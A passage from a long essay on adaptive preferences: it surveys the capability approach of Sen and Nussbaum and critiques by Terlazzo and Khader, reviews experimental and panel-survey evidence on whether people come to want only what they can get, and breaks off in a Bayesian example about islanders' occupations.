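Sen's alternative was to look directly at how people live. He imagined two poor men, one of whom earns more and eats more but is more undernourished, because he has a faster metabolism and a parasitic disease. Sen thought it obvious that this man did not have the higher standard of living, so neither income nor food can be the right measure. He used the word "functionings" for living conditions such as being well nourished or able to appear in public without shame, and "capabilities" for people's ability to achieve them.

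The distinction matters for the history Elster used in his argument about the Industrial Revolution. Sen noted that the British death rate fell steadily between about 1780 and 1820, although the working class grew little richer. Between 1820 and 1840 workers became slightly richer, but the death rate stopped falling and then rose. Historians can establish both facts without knowing what people at the time wanted.

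Capabilities matter in addition to functionings because people sometimes have good reasons to go without. Someone fasting for religious reasons may be as hungry as someone who is starving, but could choose to eat. Nussbaum therefore wants governments to guarantee opportunities and let people decide whether to use them. If a woman has grown used to living without political rights or literacy, Nussbaum would give her preference for doing without them no weight when society chooses its basic principles, but would count an equally habitual preference for having them.

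Wants can still distort an assessment of capabilities. Robeyns points out in LibreTexts that a person may have an opportunity but believe it isn't available to her, or that she ought not to take it. Suppose a village school admits girls, but one girl in the village has grown up thinking school is for boys. An assessor who counts school places will conclude she freely chose not to go.

Nussbaum can avoid this conclusion because she counts a person's inner readiness as part of a capability. The capability to read, for example, requires knowing how to read as well as having access to books. But Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, shows that this solution creates a problem. A man who has learned to think only of his own interests has, in a meaningful sense, no capability to care for others, even if he is surrounded by people who need care. If readiness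 includes valuing a thing, we have to examine people's values before we can say what they are able to do. Anyone who rejects an item on Nussbaum's list after careful thought will then appear to have lacked the capability, when she may have had it and turned the item down.

### Who decides which capabilities count?

Nussbaum lists central capabilities, including bodily health, bodily integrity and practical reason, that she thinks every government should secure for its citizens. Sen declines to endorse a fixed list and would let the people concerned choose through public reasoning. Nussbaum replies that Sen relies on a list in practice, because he worries about malnourished widows but not disappointed basketball players.

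Adaptive preferences can also distort the public reasoning that is supposed to correct them. Robeyns warns in LibreTexts that a group with low aspirations may leave things off its list because it wrongly thinks they are unachievable. If the women at the kiln had drawn up a list, they might not have included equal pay. A philosopher's list avoids that danger, but someone then has to justify the philosopher's authority to write it.

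The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a way to correct people's wants without a list like Nussbaum's. He would count only the desires that survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person reflects repeatedly on the relevant facts, free of evaluative language and the influence of other people's prestige. He thought that an aversion to collecting rubbish, or to marrying someone of another race, might not survive, because people get such aversions from their culture and not from experience. Nussbaum answered that people may also need their culture to teach them to hate cruelty and love free speech, attitudes Brandt didn't want to remove. She thought he had relied on his own liberal values while claiming to use none. If so, stating the values openly, as she does, would be more honest.

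Nussbaum doesn't claim that her list is independent of what people want. She has revised it after discussions with scholars from different cultures and with women's groups, under conditions meant to make the participants equal and free from intimidation. She acknowledges that these conditions resemble items on the list. Agreement reached this way gives her some support, but people who reject the list may also reject the conditions.

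Nussbaum's other evidence is that people who gain these capabilities don't want to lose them. Women who have learned to read are glad they did, and she says that none of her stories could plausibly run in reverse. This resembles Elster's criterion for learning. Some women do return to traditional lives, but Nussbaum replies that they rarely want to take the choice away from others. Hamida Khala, a Muslim woman in Pakistan, regretted giving up the veil but strongly opposed making all women wear one.

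Nussbaum's stories don't settle the matter, because Elster's criterion depends on what someone would prefer after living under the old conditions again, and nobody in the stories has done so. Unwillingness to go back is weaker evidence, because people can also get used to privileges and resent losing them, as Nussbaum observes. Her case is stronger for literacy and clean water, which are useful to people with very different aims.

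David Clark surveyed how ordinary people in South Africa understood a good life. Their answers covered happiness and material resources as well as capabilities, and he concluded that Sen had separated these too sharply. Clark thinks the capability approach should give more room to happiness and other valuable states of mind. So a list that ignored satisfaction because it can mislead would leave out something people care about for its own sake.

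### The charge of disrespect

Critics object that capability theorists claim to know better than poor people what is good for them. *Amartya Sen as Paternalist*, published by the IEA, a British free-market think tank, contrasts Sen with the traditional liberal view that people's choices are a reasonable guide to what they value. If an economist can disregard a choice whenever he thinks oppression has shaped it, he may seem entitled to choose for the person.

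Nussbaum answers that nobody has to use the opportunities she wants to guarantee. She also denies that deferring to people's present wants is neutral. Laws and institutions help to shape those wants, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued, so people's approval of these laws and institutions justifies them no better than the employees' silence justified the firm's promotion rules. She quotes Jawaharlal Nehru, who wrote in a British prison that Indians under colonial rule had developed "the mentality of a good country-house servant" and that their highest ambition was promotion to the upper rooms. For Nussbaum, Nehru shows that recognising adaptation can begin a search for independence. But Nehru included himself among the people he was describing. The same remark from a British official would have been an insult, so his example supports self-criticism better than it supports diagnosis by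 outsiders.

Terlazzo argues that Nussbaum has answered only half of the objection. Nussbaum's guarantee of opportunities gives people what Terlazzo calls primary recognition respect, which means letting them live by their own convictions. But governments also owe people secondary recognition respect, which means treating them as authorities on their own good. Terlazzo considers a woman who wants to have her genitals cut and who, after reflection, really does find uncut genitals ugly. A state that adopts Nussbaum's list as a statement of what makes a life fully human tells this woman that her conviction could never be compatible with her flourishing, even if it doesn't stop her from acting on it.

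Terlazzo adds that a person whose deprivation first led her to such a view can shed the label "adaptive" only by changing her mind. Her view would still be called adaptive if she later had every opportunity, thought the matter through and came to the same conclusion. Someone from a privileged background could hold the same view, and the state might treat her as an authority on it. Nussbaum never says clearly how she would classify the privileged person, so Terlazzo had to reconstruct this part of her position. The objection is strongest where a state endorses Nussbaum's list as the truth about human life. Nussbaum also describes the list as a political agreement among people who disagree about such truths, and Terlazzo thinks Nussbaum wavers between the two.

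### Khader on harm

Serene Khader, who defended the reasoning of oppressed women, shared Nussbaum's concern with harm. Her 2011 definition, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes it, has three conditions. The preference must be inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing, it must have formed in conditions that were bad for her flourishing, and we must believe that she might be persuaded to change it if she examined it and experienced better conditions. LibreTexts quotes a version whose last condition is instead that she would not have formed the preference in better conditions. The two versions give different results for an old woman who thinks schooling is wrong for girls, if she would never have thought so had she gone to school but nobody could persuade her now. Her view is adaptive only under the LibreTexts version.

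Unlike Elster, Khader doesn't think these preferences have to be irrational or unconscious. She also denies that they show a lack of autonomy. She argues that if we say a deprived woman lacks autonomy, we locate the problem in her attitudes when it may lie in her circumstances, and we may end up encouraging her to abandon her whole system of values. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews replies that although it may be wrong or useless to tell people to give up their culture, it doesn't follow that their preferences are autonomous.

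Khader also lists three mistakes that outsiders make:

- They take a choice among bad options for a full account of what someone wants. Jayamma's silence about her pay is open to this misreading.
- They overlook trade-offs. A woman who risks HIV by having unprotected sex with her husband may be protecting her income and physical safety, and need not be indifferent to her health.
- They mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for deprivation.

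Khader answers the charge of paternalism by proposing that aid workers begin with only a vague idea of basic flourishing, then work out with the women what it requires and what to change. This works if the women want to flourish. Khader admits that a few people may not, and calls them the hard cases for her theory.

She doubts that money alone will change such preferences. *When Microcredit Doesn't Empower Poor Women* discusses women who still prefer a subordinate role after getting small business loans. It argues that neither Nussbaum's account nor the rival view that such women are choosing rationally under constraint fully explains this preference, and turns to people's need for recognition from others. A woman with her own income might still lose her standing among her neighbours if she stopped deferring to her husband, in which case the loan has widened her options less than it seems.

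Khader's definition depends on harm, so it leaves out the fox and probably the office worker, since people can flourish without grapes or a manager's post. It may also include too much. *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* describes a mother who cannot feed her daughter and knows that the girl's survival depends on marrying a financially stable man. According to that paper, Khader's scheme treats the mother's preference as adaptive, although she has chosen the least bad option. The paper would reserve the term for psychological traits.

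### Terlazzo on alternatives

In *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully*, Terlazzo (2016) judges a preference by the options the person had, not by the option she preferred. On her account, a preference is autonomous, and so not adaptive, only if it formed in the presence of alternatives that were valuable and live, meaning that the person could seriously imagine taking them up. A woman who wants her husband to make all the family's decisions may deserve full deference if she has considered other good ways to run a marriage. If she has never had the chance, her preference is adaptive for now, but it could become autonomous without changing. This removes the unfairness that Terlazzo found in Nussbaum's account. In her doctoral thesis, *Adaptive preferences and children's options*, Terlazzo also distinguished adults from children. She wanted to respect the preferences that adults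 already have, including adaptive ones, while preventing children from forming adaptive preferences.

*Political efficacy, respect for agency, and adaptive preferences* (2017) combines her approach with Khader's. On the combined view, a preference is adaptive only if it conflicts with basic flourishing and the person formed it without suitable alternatives. On a stricter version, suitable alternatives must really have been valuable, while on a looser one the person need only have thought them worth considering. The paper favours the looser version because it shows more respect for people's judgement, but concedes that it is less useful for fighting oppression.

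Suppose one woman eats only what her family leaves and is undernourished, while another, a farmer, thrives in the only way of life she has known. The accounts would classify their preferences as follows.

| Case | Khader | Terlazzo | Combined, stricter | Combined, looser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She eats too little, has known no alternative, and would change if she had one | Adaptive | Adaptive | Adaptive | Adaptive |
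| She eats too little, has known no alternative, but would carry on for religious reasons if she had one | Not adaptive | Adaptive | Adaptive | Adaptive |
| She eats too little, has seriously considered leaving home to beg, and would change if she had a good alternative | Adaptive | Adaptive | Adaptive | Not adaptive |
| The farmer has known no alternative but lives well | Not adaptive | Adaptive | Not adaptive | Not adaptive |

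Each account gives at least one doubtful answer. Terlazzo's account counts the farmer's harmless love of farming as adaptive, so it gives a government little help in deciding whom to worry about. Khader's account does not count the religious woman's preference as adaptive, because of what she would do with an opportunity she has never had. The looser combined view accepts the choice of a woman whose only other option was to beg. The stricter one avoids that result, but it would also reject the choice of someone who had picked from several lives that she found worthwhile and the theorist did not.

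Terlazzo's account works best as a guide to hidden constraint in the case of the farmer, whose options are narrow however happy she is. But a researcher who knew only that she was happy would have to find out what else she could have done before applying this account or any of the others.

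## Do people really come to want only what they can get?

Terlazzo, Khader and Nussbaum disagreed about which adapted wants should worry us, but they all assumed that wants do adapt. Elster relied mainly on a fable, some historians and a survey of soldiers, and Sen on examples. Psychologists have since tried to produce adaptation in experiments, by changing what people think they can get and seeing whether their wants change. For ethical reasons, they can only do this with fairly small things. Economists and sociologists have used surveys to look for adaptation to larger losses, such as poverty and disability.

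### Warming to the likely winner

For *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (2002), Kay, Jimenez and Jost surveyed 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University in the week before the American presidential election of November 2000. Each questionnaire began with a forecast, supposedly from experts who had predicted the last four elections to within one percentage point. Some people read that Al Gore would beat George W. Bush by 51% to 43%, others that Bush would win by the same margin, and others that the result would be closer or a tie. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 9, how desirable each man's presidency would be for them.

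Republicans liked Bush less when the forecast had him losing, and they disliked Gore less when it had him winning. Democrats also liked Gore less as his chances fell. They liked Bush slightly more as his chances rose, but this effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Psychologists call this tendency to see an unwelcome outcome more favourably as it becomes likelier "sweet lemons", the counterpart of sour grapes. The 88 people who supported neither party didn't show either tendency.

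Each person read one forecast and answered once, so Kay and colleagues compared groups and did not observe anyone changing their mind. A forecast that Bush will win also tells the reader that many other people like Bush, which might improve his rating for a different reason. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment in which popularity played no part. They told 203 Stanford students that the university's trustees saw a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of a change in tuition fees over the next three years. The change was a rise for some students and a cut for others, and it was either very large or small. Students objected less to a large rise when it was more likely, and they were less keen on a large cut when it was less likely. Their opinion of small changes didn't depend on the odds.

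Kay and colleagues concluded that people rationalise only what matters to them. They thought this could explain why an earlier study by the psychologists McGuire and McGuire had found no rationalisation, since the McGuires had asked students about things that may not have mattered much to them, such as higher ticket prices for big sports events.

Students rated fee cuts as more desirable than fee rises however likely the change was. The odds changed how far apart the two outcomes seemed, but there is no sign here that they reversed anyone's ranking. This is a much smaller shift than that of the office worker who no longer wants the manager's post.

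### Certain bans and likely ones

Elster could not say when a closed option would produce sour grapes and when it would produce forbidden fruit. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, proposed that the response depends on how certain the restriction is. They told 76 undergraduates that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. A third of the students read nothing more. Another third read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely come into effect. The rest read that the law would come into effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would.

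Compared with students who had read only about the experts, those who faced a law that was certain to take effect supported lower speed limits more, and those who faced a law that was only likely to take effect supported them less. Both effects appeared only among students who drove often.

Students might have assumed that a law sure to pass must be a good one. To test this, the researchers told 258 Americans about a ban on using a phone while driving, and varied whether the ban was in the United States or in India. If they were only judging how sensible the ban was, an Indian ban should have affected them in the same way as an American one, but it did not. Americans who faced a ban at home that was certain to pass said that using a phone while driving mattered less to them, while those who faced an uncertain ban said it mattered more. Whether the uncertain ban was very likely or only somewhat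 likely to pass made little difference.

These experiments were small, with about 25 people per group in the first and 32 in the second. They are also hard to reconcile with the fees experiment, in which students grew more favourable to a large rise as its likelihood went from 20% to 80%, although it was never certain. Perhaps people resent losing a freedom in a way they don't resent a higher bill, but neither team tested this.

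If certainty does matter, it would help explain why frequent promotion frustrated the soldiers in *The American Soldier*, since a soldier who was passed over could still be promoted later. The office worker's firm would do more to end her ambition by telling her that nobody in her grade is ever promoted than by turning her down and inviting her to try again. Laurin and colleagues suggested that citizens, too, may put up with a regime that seems permanent but become angry when they see similar regimes fall, as people across the Middle East did in 2011.

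People also have to notice that a rule restricts them before they can resent it. In *Response to restrictive policies* (2013), Laurin, Kay and two colleagues found that people reacted favourably to restrictive policies when nobody drew their attention to the restriction, or when they were too preoccupied to think about it. Such people may be content because they never noticed the limit, rather than because they adapted to it.

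### The day a rule takes effect

Laboratory restrictions are mostly imaginary, so *Inaugurating Rationalization* (Laurin, 2018) compared people's attitudes just before and just after three real changes took effect. The first was San Francisco's ban on selling plastic water bottles. People surveyed after the ban began thought it less inconvenient and less of a threat to their rights than people surveyed the day before it took effect.

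The second was a ban on smoking in certain places in Ontario. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* describes how Laurin asked 248 smokers how often they smoked in those places, and later asked them to recall what that frequency had been. Smokers asked again before the ban gave about the same frequency as the first time, but those asked after it had begun remembered smoking there less than they had originally reported. Laurin thinks they adjusted their memories so that the ban would seem a smaller loss. Another possible explanation is that they were embarrassed to admit to something that was now against the rules.

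The third study followed 621 Americans before and after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. They were nearly twice as likely to become more favourable to him across the inauguration as in the weeks before it. Even people who disliked the idea of his presidency became slightly more positive on average. It made no difference whether they said they had recently learned something that changed their opinion of him, which counts against the idea that they were simply responding to news.

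Trump's victory was certain after the election, and nobody's legal options changed between then and the inauguration. But the inauguration made his presidency part of people's lives. So certainty may not be enough to make people adjust, and they may put off adjusting until they have to live with the outcome. Laurin could not randomly assign people to live before or after an event, and other things happened in the same weeks. But the three events had little in common apart from taking effect, so no single rival explanation easily accounts for all three.

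### Telling people they have failed

In *Greener grass or sour grapes?*, Sjåstad, Baumeister and Ent (2020) studied personal failures like the fox's inability to jump high enough. They ran six experiments with 1,304 people in Norway and the United States. In most of them, participants took a practice round of a cognitive test, and the researchers told a random half that they had scored in the bottom 20% and the other half that they had scored in the top 20%. Everyone then predicted how they would feel if they reached the top 10% on the real test.

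People who thought they had done badly predicted less happiness from a top score on the real test. In the last experiment they also predicted less pride and gratitude, and said that the test had little to do with who they were or how well they would do in life, as Sjåstad explains in Scientific American's *Does Failure Make Victory Seem Sweeter?*. The researchers then told everyone that they had scored at the top on the real test. Those who had first "failed" were just as happy as the others, and much happier than they had predicted.

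These participants resemble the fox more closely than anyone in the other experiments, but it isn't clear that they had stopped wanting to do well. If they had, a top score should have pleased them less. They seem to have underestimated how much they cared until they succeeded. On Elster's scheme this is partly wishful thinking, since they held a comforting false belief about their own future feelings. A survey taken between the two rounds would still have been misleading, because they would have sincerely reported attaching little value to a success that would have delighted them.

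The main exception was people with a strong general drive to achieve, who correctly predicted that a big improvement would make them happy even after a bad practice round. The failure in the experiment was also very mild, because everyone knew the real test was still to come, whereas the office worker has been turned down twice and five years have passed.

### Does choosing change what people want?

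Elster explained sour grapes by cognitive dissonance, and for fifty years much of the evidence for dissonance came from an experiment that the psychologist Jack Brehm published in 1956. In this "free-choice" experiment, a person rates a set of goods, chooses between two that she rated about equally, and then rates them all again. She usually rates the chosen one higher than before and the rejected one lower. Psychologists call this widening gap "spread" and took it to show that people talk themselves into their choices.

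Chen and Risen argued in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that spread would appear even if nobody's preferences had changed. Suppose a woman likes one art print at 7 out of 10 and another at 5, but she first rates them a little carelessly and gives both a 6. She then picks the print she likes better. When she rates them again, more carefully, she gives them 7 and 5. A psychologist would record a spread of 2 and conclude that choosing had changed her preferences, although they had stayed the same. People's ratings are imprecise, so their choices reveal something about their preferences that the first ratings missed, and the usual analysis mistakes the resulting spread for an effect of choosing.

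A similar mistake can occur without any ratings. Suppose we know nothing about how a child ranks an apple, a banana and a cherry. There are six possible orders, and the child prefers the banana to the cherry in three of them. The child now takes the apple over the banana. Only three orders are compatible with that choice:

- apple, banana, cherry
- apple, cherry, banana
- cherry, apple, banana

The cherry ranks above the banana in two of the three orderings. So if we next offer the banana and the cherry, we should expect about two-thirds of children to take the cherry, even if none of them has turned against the banana. Researchers who ran this type of experiment on children and monkeys used an even split as their baseline. When subjects chose the previously rejected option less than half the time, the researchers took this as evidence that the subjects had devalued it.

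Chen and Risen also offered a mathematical proof. They assumed that ratings and choices both reflect people's true preferences at least partly, and that ratings do so imperfectly. From this they claimed to derive that spread must be positive on average, even for people whose preferences never change. Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, found that the general theorem is false. Someone might rate two prints 7 and 5 when her true values are 6.5 and 5.5. If she chooses the first print and then rates both accurately, the gap shrinks from 2 to 1, so the spread is negative. Alós-Ferrer and Shi showed that the claim holds when the two initial ratings are equal, as in the example of the woman who gave both prints 6. They also agreed that the design was flawed, because a sound experiment should find no change on average in people whose preferences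 haven't changed.

Chen and Risen's own experiment matters more than the disputed theorem. They asked 80 students to rank fifteen art prints twice. Every student also chose between the prints that he or she had first ranked seventh and ninth, half of them before the second ranking and half after it. Among students who had already chosen, the chosen and rejected prints moved apart by an average of 2.20 places. Among those who had not yet chosen, and didn't know that they would have to, the prints moved apart by 1.75 places, so about four-fifths of the apparent effect of choosing was present before any choice. The difference between the groups was no larger than chance could explain.

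Psychologists then redesigned the experiment to remove the flaw. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined 43 studies that used corrected designs, with a total of 2,191 participants. They found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), which is small to medium by the usual conventions. They found no sign that the effect came from journals publishing only successful studies. So choosing does change preferences, although the original design could not show this.

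The fox did not choose to go without grapes, however, and most people with narrow options did not choose to have so few. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, Sharot and colleagues (2010) had people rate holiday destinations before and after a blind choice, in which they believed they were choosing but could not see the options. Their ratings shifted towards the destinations they believed they had chosen, but did not shift when a computer openly chose for them. If this result holds more widely, the free-choice experiments show how people come to terms with their own decisions, but show little about how they adjust to decisions made by others.

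Some choices do not change people's preferences either. In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) controlled what participants chose, without deceiving them, by pairing a lottery with another that was obviously better or obviously worse. Later the participants chose between the original lottery and a new one, for real money. They picked the original almost equally often whether they had previously taken it or turned it down. The first choice involved no sacrifice, so they had nothing to rationalise.

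A second classic experiment has also failed to replicate. In it, people write an essay against their own opinion, and dissonance theory predicts that they will change their minds more if they felt free to refuse. Researchers in 39 laboratories in 19 countries repeated it with nearly 4,900 people, most of them students writing in favour of higher tuition fees. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, students who wrote for higher fees became more favourable to them than students who wrote on a neutral topic, but those who had a choice changed no more than those who were told to write. A later reanalysis, *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, suggests that features of the method, such as the laboratory settings, may explain the failure. The result is less damaging to Elster's argument than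 to dissonance theory, because he is concerned with people who have no choice, and the students without a choice did change their attitudes. But they may simply have found their own arguments persuasive.

### The healthy complain and the sick do not

Sen's best-known evidence is a 1944 health survey of widows and widowers near Calcutta, taken the year after the Bengal famine. Of the widowers, 48.5% said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of the widows. Sen had no reason to think the widows were healthier, and good reason to think many were worse off. He concluded that the widows had learned not to see their own condition as something to complain about.

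Sen (2002), in *Health*, warned that self-reported illness can be "extremely misleading". People in Kerala live longer than people in most of India, and almost all of its young people can read, yet Kerala's residents report more illness than those of any other state. People in Bihar have shorter lives and worse schooling, but report very little illness. Sen thought that people with little education and few clinics come to see treatable conditions as normal. Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap (2017), in *Morbidity in India since 1944*, reviewed decades of surveys and found that the ranking hardly changes. Reported illness stays well above the national average in Kerala, Tamil Nadu, West Bengal, Punjab and Andhra, and well below it in Assam, Bihar, Madhya Pradesh, Rajasthan and Uttar Pradesh.

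If Sen is right about individuals, people with the least schooling should report the least illness. Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues (2009) tested this with Indian data in *Are self-reports of health and morbidities in developing countries misleading?* and found the opposite. People with no education were more likely than the most educated to report any illness at all, sickness in the past fifteen days, sickness in the past year, and poor overall health. Subramanian and colleagues concluded that researchers should be less dismissive of what poor people say about their health.

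Both findings can be true, because Subramanian and colleagues compared individuals with different amounts of schooling, while Sen compared states. A state with more doctors has more people who know what is wrong with them, and a state where people live longer has more old people with chronic diseases. Either could raise reported illness in Kerala even if nobody had adapted.

The 2009 result also concerns only the direction of the gap. Suppose 40% of uneducated people and 20% of educated people are ill, but a quarter of the uneducated people who are ill don't think of themselves as ill. A survey will then find illness in 30% of the uneducated and 20% of the educated, which gets the direction right but misses half of the difference. In poor countries, rich and poor people do tend to differ less in how they rate their health than in malnutrition and death rates, as we would expect if something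 like this were going on. So Sen was probably wrong to suggest that self-reports generally get the order wrong, but the reports may well understate how much worse off the poor are.

Some apparent adaptation is also just missing information. Vellakkal, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Socioeconomic inequalities in non-communicable diseases prevalence in India*, point out that unequal access to health care biases surveys that ask about diagnosed diseases. A man who has never seen a doctor can't report a diagnosis of high blood pressure, so we can't infer from his answer what he has learned to put up with.

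### A changed want or a changed scale?

A widow in poor health who says her health is fine may want to be free of pain as much as anyone does, but use "fine" for a condition that a widower would call bad. Her answer would then reflect a change in how she rates her health rather than in what she wants. The same may be true of anyone who reports being "satisfied" after years of hardship.

*Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (Gary King and colleagues, 2004) described a way to detect when people use the same rating scale differently. Respondents rate themselves, then use the same scale to rate imaginary people in short descriptions called anchoring vignettes. Suppose two women both call their own health "good". Each then reads about a woman who gets out of breath carrying water and whose back hurts every night. The first rates this woman's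 health as bad, and the second rates it as good. The second evidently has a lower standard for good health, so her own "good" may describe a worse condition than the first woman's. A researcher can correct for this by comparing each woman's rating of herself with her rating of the woman in the vignette.

King and colleagues applied the method to political power. When they asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in what their government did, the Chinese reported having more, although Mexicans had recently voted out a party that had governed for seventy years. The order reversed when respondents' ratings of themselves were compared with their ratings of imaginary people with more or less influence. Many Chinese respondents placed themselves below an imaginary person who had no say. A question about satisfaction or influence could therefore have hidden a severe constraint, which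 the vignettes revealed without anyone having to judge whose preferences were defective.

The method assumes that everybody understands the vignette in the same way and judges themselves by the standard they apply to the person in it. The second assumption is doubtful for some of the people in this literature. If Jayamma thought low pay was normal for all women, she would also be lenient about an underpaid woman in a vignette, and the correction would work. But a person who has talked herself out of an ambition may still see that giving it up would be a loss for somebody else. Vignettes miss excuses like hers, which people make only for themselves.

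They also don't measure wants directly. To find out whether the second woman wants better health, a researcher would have to ask what she would give up for it, or offer her treatment and see whether she takes it.

### Years of poverty and disability

People's responses to small losses in experiments may be a poor guide to how they respond to large, lasting ones. The best evidence on large, lasting losses comes from panel surveys, in which researchers ask the same people about their lives every year and can compare each person's answers over time.

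*Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data* (Andrew Clark, Conchita D'Ambrosio and Simone Ghislandi, 2016) used panel data on almost 54,000 people living in Germany between 1985 and 2012. People became less satisfied with their lives when they fell into poverty, and the deeper the poverty, the larger the drop. If they adapted, their satisfaction should have recovered over time while they remained poor. The researchers found little sign of this, whatever had made people poor.

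This is strong evidence against the idea that people get used to anything. A change in how people used the scale would also have produced an apparent recovery, so neither adaptation nor a change in scale use can have had much effect, unless some further decline in their lives was cancelling it out. But these were mostly people, such as Germans who had lost their jobs, who had known something better and lived among neighbours who still had it, so they had a clear idea of what they were missing. Sen and Nussbaum were concerned with women who had been poor all their lives in villages where everyone else was poor.

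People often cite disability as an example of successful adaptation, largely because of a 1978 study by Philip Brickman and colleagues, in which 29 people paralysed in accidents were less unhappy than outsiders might expect. They were still clearly less happy than the comparison group, and Brickman's team had not measured anyone's happiness before the accident. Richard Lucas's *Long-term disability is associated with lasting changes in subjective well-being* (2007) measured satisfaction both before and after people became disabled, following 679 Germans for about seven years each way and 272 British people for a shorter time. Their satisfaction fell by 0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations, with the largest drops among the severely disabled, and recovered little afterwards.

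Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee also used British panel data in *Does happiness adapt?* (2008), but reached a more hopeful conclusion. They estimated that people recovered about 30% of the initial loss if their disability was severe and about 50% if it was moderate. On either estimate, most severely disabled people did not return to where they had been. A partial recovery also does not show that people stopped wanting what they had lost. Someone may be happier because she has found new work, better equipment or kinder friends, and still wish she could walk.

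### Girls and women leaders

If narrow options lower people's wants, wider ones should raise them. India has provided an unusually good test of this. Since 1993 it has reserved a third of village council leaderships for women, and in West Bengal officials effectively chose the villages at random. For *Female Leadership Raises Aspirations and Educational Attainment for Girls* (2012), Lori Beaman and colleagues went to 495 West Bengal villages and surveyed 8,453 adolescents aged 11 to 15, and their parents, about education, age at marriage and future work. In villages that had never had a reserved leadership, parents were more ambitious for their sons than for their daughters, and boys were more ambitious than girls.

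In villages that had reserved the leader's post for a woman in two successive elections, the gap between parents' ambitions for boys and girls was 25% smaller, and the gap between adolescent boys' and girls' own ambitions was 32% smaller. Girls had caught up with boys in schooling and spent less time on housework. Because the villages had been selected at random, the women leaders almost certainly caused these differences. No one can be as sure what causes the difference in ambition between younger and older women in American companies.

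This looks like a release from adaptation, but that depends on what the women leaders changed. Beaman and colleagues found no evidence that jobs for young women had improved, and they thought the leaders mattered mainly as role models. If so, the girls began to want more because they saw that more was possible, as the malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh did after the government's awareness programme. But a girl of twelve needs her parents' permission to stay at school, so once her parents became more ambitious for her, she had options she hadn't had before. Other people's expectations are part of a child's feasible set, so the study can't fully separate a change in what girls wanted from a change in what they were allowed to do.

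We also don't know whether these girls once wanted more and gave it up, as Elster's account requires. At eleven, they might not have thought about it yet.

Tania Burchardt, whose work Robeyns describes in LibreTexts, used a British survey that has followed people born in 1970. Among sixteen-year-olds who could have continued in full-time education, those with a history of deprivation were much less likely to do so. Burchardt counted this as an injustice because the choice depended so systematically on earlier disadvantage. Her finding is weaker evidence for adaptation than the Indian study, since a poor sixteen-year-old may want to stay at school but leave because her family needs her wages.

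### How common is it?

Nobody has measured what share of contented people have adapted, and none of these methods could measure it. In 2009, David Clark reviewed the research on developing countries and wrote that it gives "only limited support for the adaptation argument". Later studies broadly support his conclusion, at least if the adaptation argument is that deprived people generally end up content.

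There is much better support for the weaker claim that people commonly become somewhat more favourable to things they can't avoid and somewhat less interested in things they can't have. The shift is usually modest. Partisans still preferred their own candidate, and students still preferred lower fees. Such a shift is most likely when the limit seems final, when people care about what they are losing, and when they have begun to live without it. People with no stake don't adapt, because they have no loss to come to terms with. People who still see a chance of getting something may want it more.

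People readily change what they say they value and how good they expect success to feel. Their satisfaction with life adapts more slowly when their circumstances become much worse, and among the Germans who became poor it hardly adapted at all. So an employer or a government should worry less that people in serious hardship will report being happy, and more that they will fail to mention, or sincerely dismiss, particular things they could have had. The office worker's satisfaction with her job is probably a fair guide to how her days go, but her opinion of the manager's post is much less reliable.

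The largest gap in the evidence concerns people deprived since birth. Researchers can't use panel surveys to compare these people's present lives with better years, because they have had none, and can't randomly assign children to grow up deprived. In the West Bengal study, which comes closest to filling this gap, girls' ambitions rose within two elections.

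## When does a match between wants and options show that the options shaped the wants?

Researchers who studied adaptation usually knew what had happened to people's options and looked for an effect on their wants. An employer reading a contented worker's survey has to reason in the other direction. He can see that she wants what she has, and must work out whether she wants it because she can't have anything else. Knowing that people generally adapt somewhat doesn't tell him whether she did.

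### Signs an outsider can look for

Elster suggested several signs that an outsider can check without knowing how a person came by a want. One is whether the person is free to refuse what they want. If a man wants to go to church and knows that he is free to go or stay away, his want can't be an adaptation to having no choice. He may still have bad reasons for going, such as snobbery.

Freedom to refuse an option is weaker evidence against adaptation when a person has several things to choose from. The fox is free to leave the blackberries uneaten, yet he may prefer them to grapes only because he can't reach the grapes. The office worker can resign whenever she likes, but this doesn't show that she would prefer her job to the manager's post if she could have either. To rule out adaptation, she would have to be free to take the manager's post, the option she ranks lower. Elster didn't think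 the test of freedom to refuse carried over directly from freedom to welfare, because people can always decline to consume something.

For welfare, Elster relied on two other signs. He thought adaptation was less likely the more options a person has and the further her wants go beyond them. We should therefore suspect adaptation when someone with few options is content. He thought we might also suspect it in someone with many options if the thing she wants most in the world is one of them.

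Elster also treated a person's out-of-reach wants as evidence about their other wants. A prisoner who still longs to travel, see his children and run a business has evidently not limited his wants to what prison allows. That gives us some reason to believe him when he says he likes the prison library. Elster considered this weaker evidence than freedom to refuse, and Jayamma's case suggests that it can be very weak. She was resigned about her pay but not about her bodily integrity, so what someone wants in one part of her life may be poor evidence about her wants in another. People can also want something because it is out of reach, as with forbidden fruit.

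### How much does a match tell us?

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, can show how strong such signs are. In an example with made-up numbers, an island offers only three occupations: fishing, boatbuilding and sheep farming. A researcher asks each islander which occupation they would most like from a list of thirty that includes those three. Islanders whose wants have adapted always name one of the three. The others are equally likely to name any of the thirty, so one in ten of them names an available occupation by chance. Before asking, the researcher thinks that 20% of the islanders have adapted.

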